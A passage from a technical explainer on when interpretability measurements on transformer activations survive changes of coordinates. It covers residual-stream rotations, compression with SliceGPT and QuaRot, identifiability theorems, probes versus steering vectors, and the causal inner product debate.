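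The neuron from the first section had input weights (1, −1) and a value of 0.2 when the stream was (0.8, 0.6). If its output vector is (0.5, 1), it adds (0.1, 0.2), which moves the stream to (0.9, 0.8). If we rotate the stream and both of the neuron's vectors anticlockwise by 90 degrees, the stream becomes (−0.6, 0.8), the input weights become (1, 1), and the output vector becomes (−1, 0.5). The neuron's value is still 0.2, so it moves the stream to (−0.8, 0.9), which is (0.9, 0.8) rotated by the same 90 degrees.

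All layers have to share one rotation because the residual connection adds each block's output to the existing stream, and the sum is only correct if both use the same axes. Giving each layer its own rotation would require an extra matrix on the residual connection.

### What normalization allows

If blocks read the stream directly, any invertible linear map would work in place of the rotation, as long as its inverse transpose was applied to the reading weights. Normalization prevents this. Many models use *RMSNorm*, which divides the vector by its length, up to a constant, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a *gain*.

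A rotation doesn't change lengths, so rotating before the division gives the same result as rotating after it. Uniform rescaling also works. If one doubles the embeddings and everything the blocks write, the stream doubles everywhere, and the division removes the factor of two before any block reads it. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant before dividing, which makes the rescaling slightly inexact.) Stretching a single axis does not work. Doubling the first coordinate turns (0.8, 0.6) into (1.6, 0.6), whose length is 1.71, while (0, 1) keeps its length of 1. Normalization then divides the two activations by different factors, and no fixed matrix can undo that for every activation.

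The gains are an obstacle to rotation because each one applies to a particular native axis. Suppose they are 2 and 1. The normalized activation (0.8, 0.6) becomes (1.6, 0.6), and its dot product with the weights (1, −1) is 1.0. If we rotate the activation and the weights by 90° but leave the gains where they are, the result is (−1.2, 0.8) · (1, 1) = −0.4 instead of 1.0. Multiplying the gains into the weights before rotating fixes this. The weights become (2, −1), and their dot product with (0.8, 0.6) is 1.0. After the rotation, the weights are (1, 2), and their dot product with (−0.6, 0.8) is still 1.0.

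Older models such as GPT-2 use *LayerNorm*, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. For example, it turns (3, 1, 2) into (1, −1, 0) before dividing. The subtraction removes the component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so if a rotation moves this direction, applying it to the input does not simply rotate the output. Ashkboos and colleagues build the subtraction into the embeddings and the output weights, so that the stream always has an average of zero and RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm.

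If every block and the unembedding read the stream through LayerNorm, adding 5 to every coordinate of the stream also leaves what they receive unchanged.

Some models use the same table of vectors for the embedding and the unembedding. A rotation keeps the two identical, but moving the final normalization layer's gains into the unembedding makes them differ, so the rewritten model has to store two tables.

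A transformer's weights can't simply be rewritten to apply the general map from the softmax derivation, because the final activation comes out of a normalization whose gains can stretch it along the native axes but cannot shear it. The derivation describes which coordinate changes preserve the probabilities, and a particular architecture may allow only some of them.

Training can still favor some rotations over others. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) describes a residual stream that has no rotational preference before training and has a privileged basis afterward.

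### Rotating real models to compress them

Engineers use these rotations to reduce the compute needed to run language models. SliceGPT rotates the stream so that the first axes follow the directions in which activations vary most. It then deletes the last axes, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. Only the deletion affects the output. The method removed up to 25 per cent of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B, OPT 66B and Phi-2, and the sliced models kept 99, 99 and 90 per cent, respectively, of the originals' performance on tasks they had not been fine-tuned for.

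*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses rotation for a different purpose, to store a model's numbers in only 4 bits, which allows just 16 values. If one coordinate is far larger than the rest, the 16 values have to cover its range, and the small coordinates all round to nearly the same number. QuaRot avoids this by rotating with a *Hadamard matrix*, whose entries differ only in sign. In four dimensions, such a rotation can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but no unusually large coordinate. After rotation and rounding, LLAMA-2 70B kept 99 per cent of its performance on similar tasks.

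Both methods are good evidence that the symmetry holds in full-sized models, but it is exact only with exact arithmetic. *DFRot* (2024) reports that random Hadamard rotations gave better compressed models than other random rotations, and that later methods, SpinQuant and OSTQuant, improved on these by training the rotation. The rotated models all compute the same function before rounding, so the differences in quality must come from the rounding.

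### Neurons and attention heads

In an MLP, rotating the neurons' values before the nonlinearity and back afterward generally changes the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 90 degrees first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). To rotate the neurons' values, QuaRot has to add an operation that runs every time the model does.

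Reordering the neurons in a layer changes a network's weights but not the function it computes. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives the standard example, which is swapping the incoming and outgoing connections of two neurons. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each layer, and the number of ways to order them has more than 9,000 digits. Reordering moves each neuron but keeps its value on every input, whereas rotating the residual stream replaces each axis with a mixture of many axes.

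Some neurons can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its value, and halving its output vector cancels the change. Many newer models, including LLAMA-2, use a gated design in which a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, only one of which passes through the nonlinearity. One can multiply the other number by any nonzero factor and divide the output vector by the same factor. If the factor is negative, a neuron that was positive for some concept becomes negative for it.

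Attention scores are also dot products, between a query *q* and a key *k*, so they allow the same kind of coordinate change as the output. Within each head, one can replace *q* by Λ*q* and *k* by Λ⁻ᵀ*k*, for any invertible matrix Λ, without changing the scores, and build the change into the weights that produce *q* and *k*.

Newer models reduce this freedom by using *rotary position encoding*, which groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair, as a point in a plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Different planes turn at different speeds. The score then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. To leave every score unchanged, Λ must give the same result whether it acts before or after these rotations, for every distance between tokens. Yao and colleagues prove that, if all the speeds differ, the only maps with this property rotate and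 rescale each plane separately. For a head with 64 coordinates, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096.

The remaining freedom is enough to change the angles between keys. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are perpendicular. Doubling the components in the first plane of every key and halving them in every query leaves all the scores the same, but the keys become (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), and the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.6. Whether a measurement changes with the choice of coordinates therefore depends on where in the network one takes it.

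Position encoding doesn't affect the values that a head averages. Any invertible linear map applied to all of a head's value vectors also applies to their weighted average, and the matrix that writes the result to the residual stream can undo it. Ashkboos and colleagues use this to build a separate rotation into each head of LLAMA-2. They can't do the same for queries and keys, because a Hadamard rotation mixes the planes that position encoding rotates, so they rotate queries and keys while the model runs.

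### Symmetry is not identifiability

Everything so far has been about *symmetry*, which means that, given one set of weights, certain changes leave the function exactly the same. *Identifiability* is the converse question of whether two models with the same output probabilities must have activations related by one of these changes, or could be entirely different inside.

Symmetry is a property of an architecture and can be checked with algebra. It does not establish how two networks that started from different random weights are related. Identifiability theorems cover such pairs, but only under assumptions about both models.

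### What equal outputs determine

Roeder and colleagues prove that, under one main assumption, two models with equal output probabilities have final activations that differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof is short. For any two words *a* and *b*, equal probabilities mean equal log odds. With primes marking the second model, this gives

*l*′ · (*g*′(*a*) − *g*′(*b*)) = *l* · (*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*))

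If the activations have *M* dimensions, collect *M* such pairs of words and make the differences the columns of a matrix, *L* for the first model and *L*′ for the second. The equations combine into

*L*′ᵀ*l*′ = *L*ᵀ*l*

If both matrices are invertible, *l*′ equals a fixed matrix times *l* for every context. The theorem thus shows that the linear freedom in the softmax derivation is the only freedom at this layer.

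The main assumption, called *diversity*, is that *M* word differences can be chosen so that both matrices are invertible. This requires at least *M* + 1 words. The earlier example had two words in two dimensions, one too few. Its only log odds come from the difference between the logits, which is 1 for both *l* = (1, 2) and *l* = (5, 6), so the probabilities can't distinguish these activations. If we add a third word at (0, 0), the log odds of the first two words against it are 1 and 2, which gives back *l* = (1, 2). Real language models have more than enough words. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

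The two models can have different architectures, but they must have the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions in the final activation. They must also give exactly equal probabilities, which independently trained models almost never do.

Roeder and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, using *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds the linear maps that best match two sets of activations. Its average score is 1 if each set is a linear function of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. In small image models, the score rose with more training, more data and larger networks. When they compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the last layers matched each other much better than earlier layers did. This fits the theorem but does not strictly test it, because the four models have different widths and assign different probabilities.

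### Parts of an activation that the output ignores

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the assumptions of diversity and equal width. It starts from the fact that some parts of an activation may never affect the difference between any two logits. In the two-word example, only the component of *l* along (−1, 1) affects this difference. The component along (1, 1) adds the same amount to both logits, so it could be any function of the context.

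The word differences, the context vectors, or both may span only part of the space. Marconato and colleagues project each set of vectors onto the part that affects the dot products. They prove that two models have equal output probabilities if and only if these projections differ by an invertible linear map. The projected spaces must have the same dimension in both models, even if the full spaces do not. For example, a three-dimensional model whose word differences all lie in a plane can be equivalent to a two-dimensional model. Outside these subspaces, the two models can differ in any way, including non-linearly.

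Suppose a linear probe on a model's activation for a text can predict how the model would answer an added question, such as "Is the text written in English?" If the probe depends only on the part of the activation that affects the output, then every model with the same output probabilities has a probe that works equally well. This is not guaranteed if the probe relies on the rest of the activation. Similarly, if the vector difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the one between "lucky" and "luckiest" in one model, the two are guaranteed to be parallel in the other models only within the part that affects the output.

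This can explain why certain linear structures would appear in every model of the same text, but it assumes that both models match the true distribution of text exactly. That may be impossible, because softmax never assigns a probability of zero and some sequences presumably never occur.

The directions that the unembedding ignores could also matter for *continuous thought*, a technique in which a model feeds its own activations back in as input instead of choosing a token first. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that even an ideal next-token predictor's activations can vary freely in these directions. Good next-token predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model will behave well when it continues from its own activations.

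### Nearly equal outputs

The theorems assume that two models agree exactly, but trained models agree only approximately. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that the theorems do not extend to approximate agreement as it is usually measured, because two models with a small KL divergence between their output distributions can still have dissimilar representations.

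That measure is the *KL divergence*, the average difference between two models' log probabilities, weighted by the probabilities that the first model assigns. The usual training objective is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the data. Because of the weighting, unlikely outcomes hardly count. Suppose two models both give the label "cat" a probability of 99.99 per cent for an image. The first splits the remainder 9 to 1 between "dog" and "truck", and the second splits it 1 to 9. The KL divergence is only about 0.0002, but the log odds of "dog" against "truck" are 2.2 in the first model and −2.2 in the second. The proof uses log odds like these to recover the activation.

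Nielsen and colleagues generalize this. They give every label a vector of the same length and place each activation closest to the vector of its correct label. A second model uses the same vectors but assigns them to different labels, and moves the activations to match. As the label vectors grow longer, both models become nearly certain of the correct label, so their outputs converge, but the activations stay fixed and no linear map relates the two sets. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the canonical correlation between the activations stayed at about 0.001. Two models can therefore both be arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have unrelated final activations.

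The construction is artificial, but something similar happened in small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Nielsen and colleagues restricted the final activations to two dimensions to plot them. In one run the "truck" images lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The test losses were almost the same, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is not small, so the result illustrates the mechanism more than it confirms the theorem. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so large models may be less prone to the problem.

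A follow-up found a measure of closeness that does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the two models' logits directly, after shifting them to average zero for each input. If *d* is the root-mean-square distance between these logits and *M* is the number of dimensions, then

canonical correlation ≥ 1 − *d*² / (*M*μ)

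Here μ is the smallest of the variances of the first model's logits along the *M* directions in which they vary. If the logits hardly vary in one of these directions, μ is close to zero and the bound is weak.

A small KL divergence also implies a small logit distance if no probability falls below some minimum τ, but the guarantee is weak. The squared distance is only guaranteed to be at most the KL divergence times 4(log τ)²/τ. With GPT-2's vocabulary, τ can be at most 1/50,257, which makes the factor at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic terms, the dependence on τ can't be improved.

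This affects *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's output probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimize the KL divergence and others to match the logits. On a small artificial problem, all the students were 99.9 per cent accurate, but their canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit-matching students. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, the correlations were 0.52 and about 0.77, while accuracy differed by only about one percentage point.

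They also used images of birds with 33 possible attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The teacher represented these attributes linearly. Probes for the attributes did only slightly better on the KL students than the 3 per cent expected by chance, although the students classified the birds well. Probes on the best logit-matching students came within 17 points of the teacher. So a student can reproduce a teacher's answers and still lose concepts that a probe could detect in the teacher. The bird models had final activations of only 10 dimensions, so it is unclear how large the effect would be in a large language model.

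### Earlier layers

The theorems of Roeder et al., Marconato et al. and Nielsen et al. cover only the last activation before the unembedding. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to earlier layers. It proves that, for a broad class of models that includes next-token predictors, representations at any layer are nearly identifiable up to a rigid transformation, meaning a rotation and a shift. The larger the allowed error, the weaker this result is. For example, queries and keys can be stretched without changing the output, so the error there is small only if something else limits the stretching.

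*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) provides some evidence from trained models. Oskin trained 12-layer transformers with the smallest GPT-2's design, changing only the random seed, and rotated one model so that its unembedding lined up with another's. If one model had been an exact rewrite of the other in rotated coordinates, this would have aligned their residual streams at every layer, because such a rewrite uses the same rotation throughout. But in the layers that do most of the computation before the answer forms, the directions for the same concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, as expected for unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space. The two models therefore differ by more than an exact symmetry of the residual stream, though they could still be related by a different rotation at each layer.

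Oskin also inserted fixed rotations partway through the network before training. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same quality on average, so training seems to work with almost any choice of axes in the middle layers. The averages exclude runs that failed to train properly, and all the models were small.

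## Which measurements survive a change of coordinates

Many different sets of activations can give a network the same outputs. A number measured on activations may therefore describe the network's function, or only one way of representing that function. Researchers can test this by changing the coordinates and checking whether the number changes. Yao and colleagues classify common measurements by the largest family of coordinate changes that leaves each one unchanged.

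### Three nested families

The smallest family is the *isometries*, which combine a rotation with a shift, which adds one fixed vector to every activation. Isometries keep all distances. *Similarities* can also multiply every coordinate by the same positive number, which changes distances but keeps angles and the ratios between distances. *Affine maps* combine any invertible linear map with a shift. They keep parallel lines parallel, so if the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", the two steps remain equal, although their length and direction may change. Each family contains the one before it.

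| Largest family it survives | Measurements | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Affine maps | Rank and span of the activations; canonical correlation (CCA) | Linear relations only |
| Similarities | Cosine between two directions; principal angles; linear CKA | Angles and ratios of distances |
| Isometries | Norms and distances; reconstruction loss | A fixed unit of length |

The span is the subspace that the activations fill, and the rank is its number of dimensions. A change of coordinates changes how the span is described, but not the subspace itself. Principal angles generalize the angle between two lines to planes and larger subspaces. Linear CKA takes the dot products between each model's activations for different inputs and compares them across two models. Reconstruction loss is the squared distance between an activation and a sparse autoencoder's copy of it.

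A small change in a measurement's definition can affect which coordinate changes it survives. Suppose the activations have variances of 4, 1 and 0.01 along three perpendicular axes. The rank is 3. Counting only the axes with at least 1 per cent of the largest variance gives 2, and so does counting those above a fixed cut-off of 0.02. Doubling every coordinate raises the variances to 16, 4 and 0.04, so the fixed cut-off now gives 3, while the relative count stays at 2. Stretching only the third axis tenfold instead makes the variances 4, 1 and 1, which raises the relative count to 3 as well. The rank is 3 in every case, but it is often uninformative because a little noise in every direction makes it as large as possible.

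A shift doesn't change the cosine in the table, which compares two directions, such as two steering vectors, because the shift cancels out of any difference between points. But it can change the cosine between raw activations. In model A from the first section, "cat" is at (1, 0) and "car" is at (−0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of −0.6. Adding (1, 0) to every point moves them to (2, 0) and (0.4, 0.8), which raises the cosine to 0.45, although no distance has changed. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine avoids this.

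When an analysis has several steps, the step most sensitive to a change of coordinates usually limits the conclusion. Arditi and colleagues, whose work Yao and colleagues discuss, studied the direction that makes a chat model refuse a request. They computed one difference between mean activations and used it in two interventions, both of which worked. In the first, they added the difference to activations, so its length determined the strength of the intervention. In the second, they removed the part of each activation that lay along the difference, so only its direction mattered. The first result is therefore evidence about a vector with a particular length, while the second is evidence only about the line along which that vector lies.

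### Why a probe is not a steering vector

A probe and a steering vector for the same concept both have one number per dimension, and researchers often treat them as one direction. In model A, the steering vector towards the animals was (1.5, −0.5), and the "animal" probe had the weights (3, −1), which is twice the steering vector. If the first axis is stretched tenfold, the steering vector becomes (15, −0.5), because it is a difference between points. The probe's weights become (0.3, −1), because the first weight must shrink tenfold to give each point the same score as before. The cosine between the two falls from 1 to 0.32.

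In general, if an invertible matrix *A* changes the activations, a steering vector *v* and a probe *w* change as follows:

*v* → *Av*

*w* → *A*⁻ᵀ*w*

A change of coordinates doesn't alter the dot product of the probe and the steering vector, which is how much adding the steering vector raises the probe's score. In the example, it is 5 before and after the change.

This matters when someone steers a model by adding the probe's weights to its activations. In A's original coordinates, this moves every point by (3, −1). In the stretched coordinates, it moves every point by (0.3, −1), which corresponds to (0.03, −1) in the original ones, a very different direction. Adding the difference of means produces the same shift in both cases.

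Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule can turn probes into nonzero steering vectors consistently under every invertible linear map. In two dimensions, for example, suppose a rule turns the probe (1, 0), which reads the first coordinate, into the vector (*a*, *b*). Doubling the second coordinate doesn't change this probe, so it can't change the vector either, and *b* must be 0. Adding the first coordinate to the second also leaves the probe unchanged, but it turns (*a*, 0) into (*a*, *a*), so *a* must be 0 too.

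Converting a probe into a steering vector requires an *inner product*, a generalised dot product that defines lengths and angles. For two probes *w* and *z* it has the form *w*ᵀ*Mz*, where *M* is a symmetric positive-definite matrix, and it converts the probe *w* into the steering vector *Mw*. Adding the probe's own weights to the activations amounts to choosing the ordinary dot product, where *M* is the identity matrix. That choice is consistent under rotations. Under uniform rescaling it still gives the right direction but the wrong length, because doubling all activations doubles a steering vector and halves a probe's weights.

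One can correct the length of a push separately from its direction. Li and colleagues, whose method Yao and colleagues analyse, multiplied a normalised probe direction by the standard deviation of the activations along it. The push then doubles when the activations double, so the method works under all similarities, but not under affine maps in general.

### An inner product from the vocabulary

Training does not determine an inner product at the last layer of a language model, so Park and colleagues choose one that makes *causally separable* concepts, meaning those that can vary independently, perpendicular. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be in both French and Russian.

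Their *causal inner product* of two concept directions *w* and *z* in the unembedding space is

⟨*w*, *z*⟩ = *w*ᵀ Cov(*u*)⁻¹ *z*

Here *u* is the unembedding vector of a word drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The covariance matrix Cov(*u*) describes how much these vectors vary along each axis and how their coordinates on different axes vary together.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words: "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (0.5, 1) and "reine" at (1.5, 1). The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (0.5, 1), so their ordinary dot product is 0.5. The covariance matrix has the rows (0.3125, 0.125) and (0.125, 0.25), and its inverse has the rows (4, −2) and (−2, 5). Multiplying the gender direction by this inverse gives (4, −2), whose dot product with the language direction is 2 − 2 = 0, so the two directions are perpendicular under the inner product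 defined by the inverse covariance. The vector (4, −2) points the same way as (1, −0.5), the steering vector from the second section that changed gender without changing language.

Park and colleagues prove that multiplying a concept's reading direction by *M*, the matrix of a causal inner product, gives the direction of its steering vector, provided that enough separable concepts exist to span the space. For example, a steering vector for gender must have a dot product of zero with the reading direction of every concept separable from gender. If *w* is the reading direction for gender, *Mw* meets this condition because a causal inner product is defined to make separable concepts orthogonal. With enough concepts, only vectors along one line meet the condition, so the steering vector must lie along *Mw*.

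The covariance formula also assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For instance, knowing that a random word is French should barely help one guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. Even with this assumption, the formula is not the only solution. A symmetric *d* × *d* matrix has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 adjustable numbers, and perpendicularity fixes *d*(*d* − 1)/2 of them. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing the remaining *d*, so they set them all to 1. However, the resulting inner product keeps its value under every affine change of coordinates, because the covariance changes along with the word vectors.

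They tested the formula on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capitalisation and translation. For each concept they averaged the differences over 4 to 63 word pairs. Under the formula, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but related ones, such as the verb forms, were not. They also steered the model on prompts such as "Long live the". Moving along the male-to-female vector raised the log odds of "queen" against "king" but left those of "King" against "king" about the same. When they moved far enough along the vector, the five most likely next words were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

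The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues, but the causal inner product did clearly better. For example, the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many separable concepts under the ordinary dot product and much less under the causal one. The difference was larger in Gemma-2B, where only the causal inner product reflected the relations between concepts. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives some independent support. Sparse autoencoders fitted to the unembedding vectors found meaningful features only after the researchers applied the transformation behind the causal inner product.

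### How much whitening produces by itself

That transformation is *whitening*, which multiplies the word vectors by the inverse square root of their covariance so that they have the same variance in every direction. The ordinary dot product of the whitened vectors is the causal inner product of the original ones. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening makes almost any concepts nearly perpendicular, including meaningless ones. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d* in size, which is 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. We should therefore expect concepts to be nearly perpendicular by default.

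This weakens the LLaMA-2 evidence considerably. Adding the gender vector changes the log odds of "King" against "king" by the causal inner product of the gender direction and the difference between those two words. If almost all such products are close to zero, the steering test would have succeeded for almost any unrelated pair of concepts. Some of the exceptions also follow from how the directions are defined. The directions from a verb to its "-ing" form and to its past tense both subtract the same base verb, and even if three word vectors *a*, *b* and *c* are perpendicular and equally long, *b* − *a* and *c* − *a* have a cosine of 0.5. The capitalisation direction is harder to explain this way. It overlapped with the directions for several language pairs but not with the one for French-to-Spanish, two languages with similar capitalisation rules.

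The objection was mainly to a second paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to concepts without natural word pairs, such as "animal". Adding the "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with this vector, and the vector must be perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors. The researchers reported this pattern for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

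Golechha and colleagues reran the code with a list of emotions, with categories made of random unrelated objects, and with random unembedding vectors from an untrained model. The same perpendicular patterns appeared each time. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose whitening has made all word vectors perpendicular to one another and of length 1. A category of any three words, represented by their mean, is then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a subcategory represented by the first word alone is (1, 0, 0). The dot product of the two is 1/3, and so is the dot product of the mean with itself, so the mean is exactly perpendicular to the step from category to subcategory, whatever the words mean. Real vocabularies have more words than dimensions, so the pattern would hold only approximately.

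Kiho Park, the lead author of both papers, replied online. One of the critics' examples was that joy and sadness came out perpendicular when they should point in opposite directions. Park said the critics had not estimated a vector for joy in their plot. When he estimated one, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the vector from joy to sadness was 0.68. The joy and sadness vectors are therefore neither perpendicular, as the critics described, nor opposite.

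Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper added three. In the first, he and his colleagues gave each concept a random parent category. The perpendicular pattern disappeared, so high dimension alone can't explain it. If a parent *p* and a child *c* are perpendicular and equally long, *p* and *c* − *p* have a cosine of −0.71, not 0. In the second, they shuffled the word vectors but kept the sets of words nested, so that {dog, sandwich, running} might be a subcategory of a larger random set. The pattern returned, as in the calculation above. In the third, they estimated parent and child from separate words, and the pattern disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

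The last comparison is the best evidence in the dispute because it removes the effect of nesting alone. It supports a link between meaning and geometry for hierarchies, but it does not fix the problems with the earlier test of independent concepts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers an explanation for the hierarchies that does not require concepts to be exactly perpendicular. Words from the same branch of WordNet tend to appear near the same other words. In embeddings learned from these co-occurrence statistics, the directions of greatest variation separate the broad branches first and the finer ones later, and language models show the same pattern.

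### An inner product that depends on the context

The causal inner product also controls the wrong quantity for some purposes, as several of its inventors now argue. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, point out that it keeps certain differences between logits constant, but the model's behaviour depends on probabilities, which depend on all the logits. An intervention can leave the difference between the logits for "King" and "king" unchanged and still move probability to unrelated words.

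Their alternative, *dual steering*, starts from the average word vector that the model predicts in a given context, with each word weighted by its probability. It adds the probe's weights *w* to this average instead of to the activation *h*, and then looks for the activation that would produce the new average. For a small step of size ε, the change Δ in the activation satisfies

Cov(*u* | *h*) Δ = ε*w*

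This again multiplies the probe by an inverse covariance, but the covariance now weights each word by its probability in this context. The conversion from probe to steering vector therefore changes as the activation moves, so no single inner product is right everywhere. Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations with a given probe score, this path leads to the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original predictions, if such an activation exists.

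In one test, Gemma-3-4B had to continue a sentence ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Plain addition of a probe for third-person verbs at first moved a good deal of probability to unrelated words such as "to". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Plain addition often worked well when the added vector was a difference between mean activations, which fits the transformation rules because such a difference is already a displacement. It could still change the ranking of unrelated words.

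In practice, dual steering still depends partly on coordinates. When the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next word, the covariance matrix has no usable inverse, so Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which brings back a little of the ordinary dot product. The theory also covers only activations that feed directly into a softmax, while most steering takes place in earlier layers.

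### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Researchers and engineers often use the cosine between two learned vectors to measure similarity in meaning. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show that this cosine can be arbitrary. They studied simple recommender models, which give each user and each item a vector and predict the user's interest in the item from the dot product of their vectors.

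Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. For a user at (2, 1), their dot-product scores are 3 and 1. If we triple the first coordinate of every film and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, the scores stay the same, but the cosine between the films becomes 0.8. Doing the same to the second coordinate instead makes the cosine −0.8. In models with as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

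Such models are usually trained with a penalty on large numbers, and whether this freedom exists depends on what the penalty applies to. If it applies to the product of the user and item tables, every rescaling is an equally good solution. If it applies to each table separately, which is similar to the weight decay common in deep learning, only rotations remain, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues note that unique cosines need not be the best measure of meaning. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, the penalty on the product gave very different item similarities under three reasonable rescalings, and the penalty on separate tables gave a further set of similarities.

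They suggest training on cosine similarity directly, or comparing the model's predictions for the items instead of its internal vectors. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. In a transformer, the problem affects cosines between attention keys but not cosines between directions in the residual stream, because the residual stream's symmetries preserve angles.

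### Stating what a claim depends on

Yao and colleagues propose that every claim about a representation should specify what it depends on. For example, a full statement of the claim that a model represents language and gender in perpendicular directions would name the reading point, such as the residual stream after layer 15, and the object, here a pair of directions. It would also give the procedure that produced the directions, such as a difference of means, the property claimed, here perpendicularity, and the *equivalence*, which is the family of coordinate changes that count as redescriptions. For angles, that family can include only similarities.

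The procedure and the property have to be consistent under the declared family of coordinate changes, and that family has to include every change the architecture allows. The example meets both conditions in the residual stream but would fail for attention keys. Declaring only isometries everywhere would not work, because the architecture allows other changes in some places. Choosing a smaller family than necessary is not an error where the architecture permits it, but it weakens the claim.

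*KeyDiff*, a method for saving memory on long texts, shows what can go wrong when the reading point is left out. It discards some of the keys that a model has stored, using the cosines between them to decide which. Since these cosines can change while the attention scores stay the same, two copies of a model that compute the same function could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest comparing two keys *k*₁ and *k*₂ by the average, over the queries *q* that actually occur, of

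(*q* · (*k*₁ − *k*₂))²

This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. It depends only on dot products between queries and keys, so it is the same in both copies. The copies call into question whether the geometry of the keys explains why KeyDiff works, but not whether it works.

Yao and colleagues argue that labeling assumptions this way makes disagreements more precise, even if the labels only rename what researchers already assume. The dispute over whitening, for example, becomes a question about which inner product makes the concepts perpendicular and what justifies choosing it.

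A more serious objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles between the keys are facts about that model even if other weights could compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this but argue that such facts describe the weights and the training procedure, not the function. Attributing them to more than a single run requires showing that they recur across random seeds and training runs, which few papers do.

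The answer is convincing for general claims about what models represent, but raw geometry still has plenty of uses. An engineer who steers or compresses one fixed model needs only that model's geometry, and the damage from rounding its activations to 4 bits depends on the native axes. Training can also push a model toward one geometry among many that compute the same function, as the separate penalties on users and items do. That geometry could well recur from run to run, even though the function alone does not determine it.

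## How architecture and training single out some axes

Training can make some of a network's native axes look different from the rest, even where the choice of coordinates doesn't affect the output. The latent space then has a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that architecture or training makes statistically different from randomly rotated ones. This happens only if something treats the axes separately, as the nonlinearity does in an MLP block. In the residual stream, the leading candidate is the *optimizer*, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

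### A nonlinearity on each neuron

Rotating the neurons' values changes what an MLP block computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Ferrando and colleagues point out that this separate treatment also encourages concepts to align with individual neurons.

Suppose an input contains concept B at strength 1 and interference of 0.2 on concept A. Each neuron subtracts 0.5 from its input and then applies ReLU. If each concept has its own neuron, (0.2, 1) becomes (0, 0.5), which removes the interference and keeps B. If the axes are rotated instead, one neuron receives (A + B)/√2 and the other receives (A − B)/√2. Their inputs are 0.85 and −0.57, and their outputs are 0.35 and 0. Rotating back gives 0.25 for both concepts, so the output no longer shows which one was present.

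This encourages concepts to align with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee it, because a layer that represents more concepts than it has neurons can't have a separate neuron for each one.

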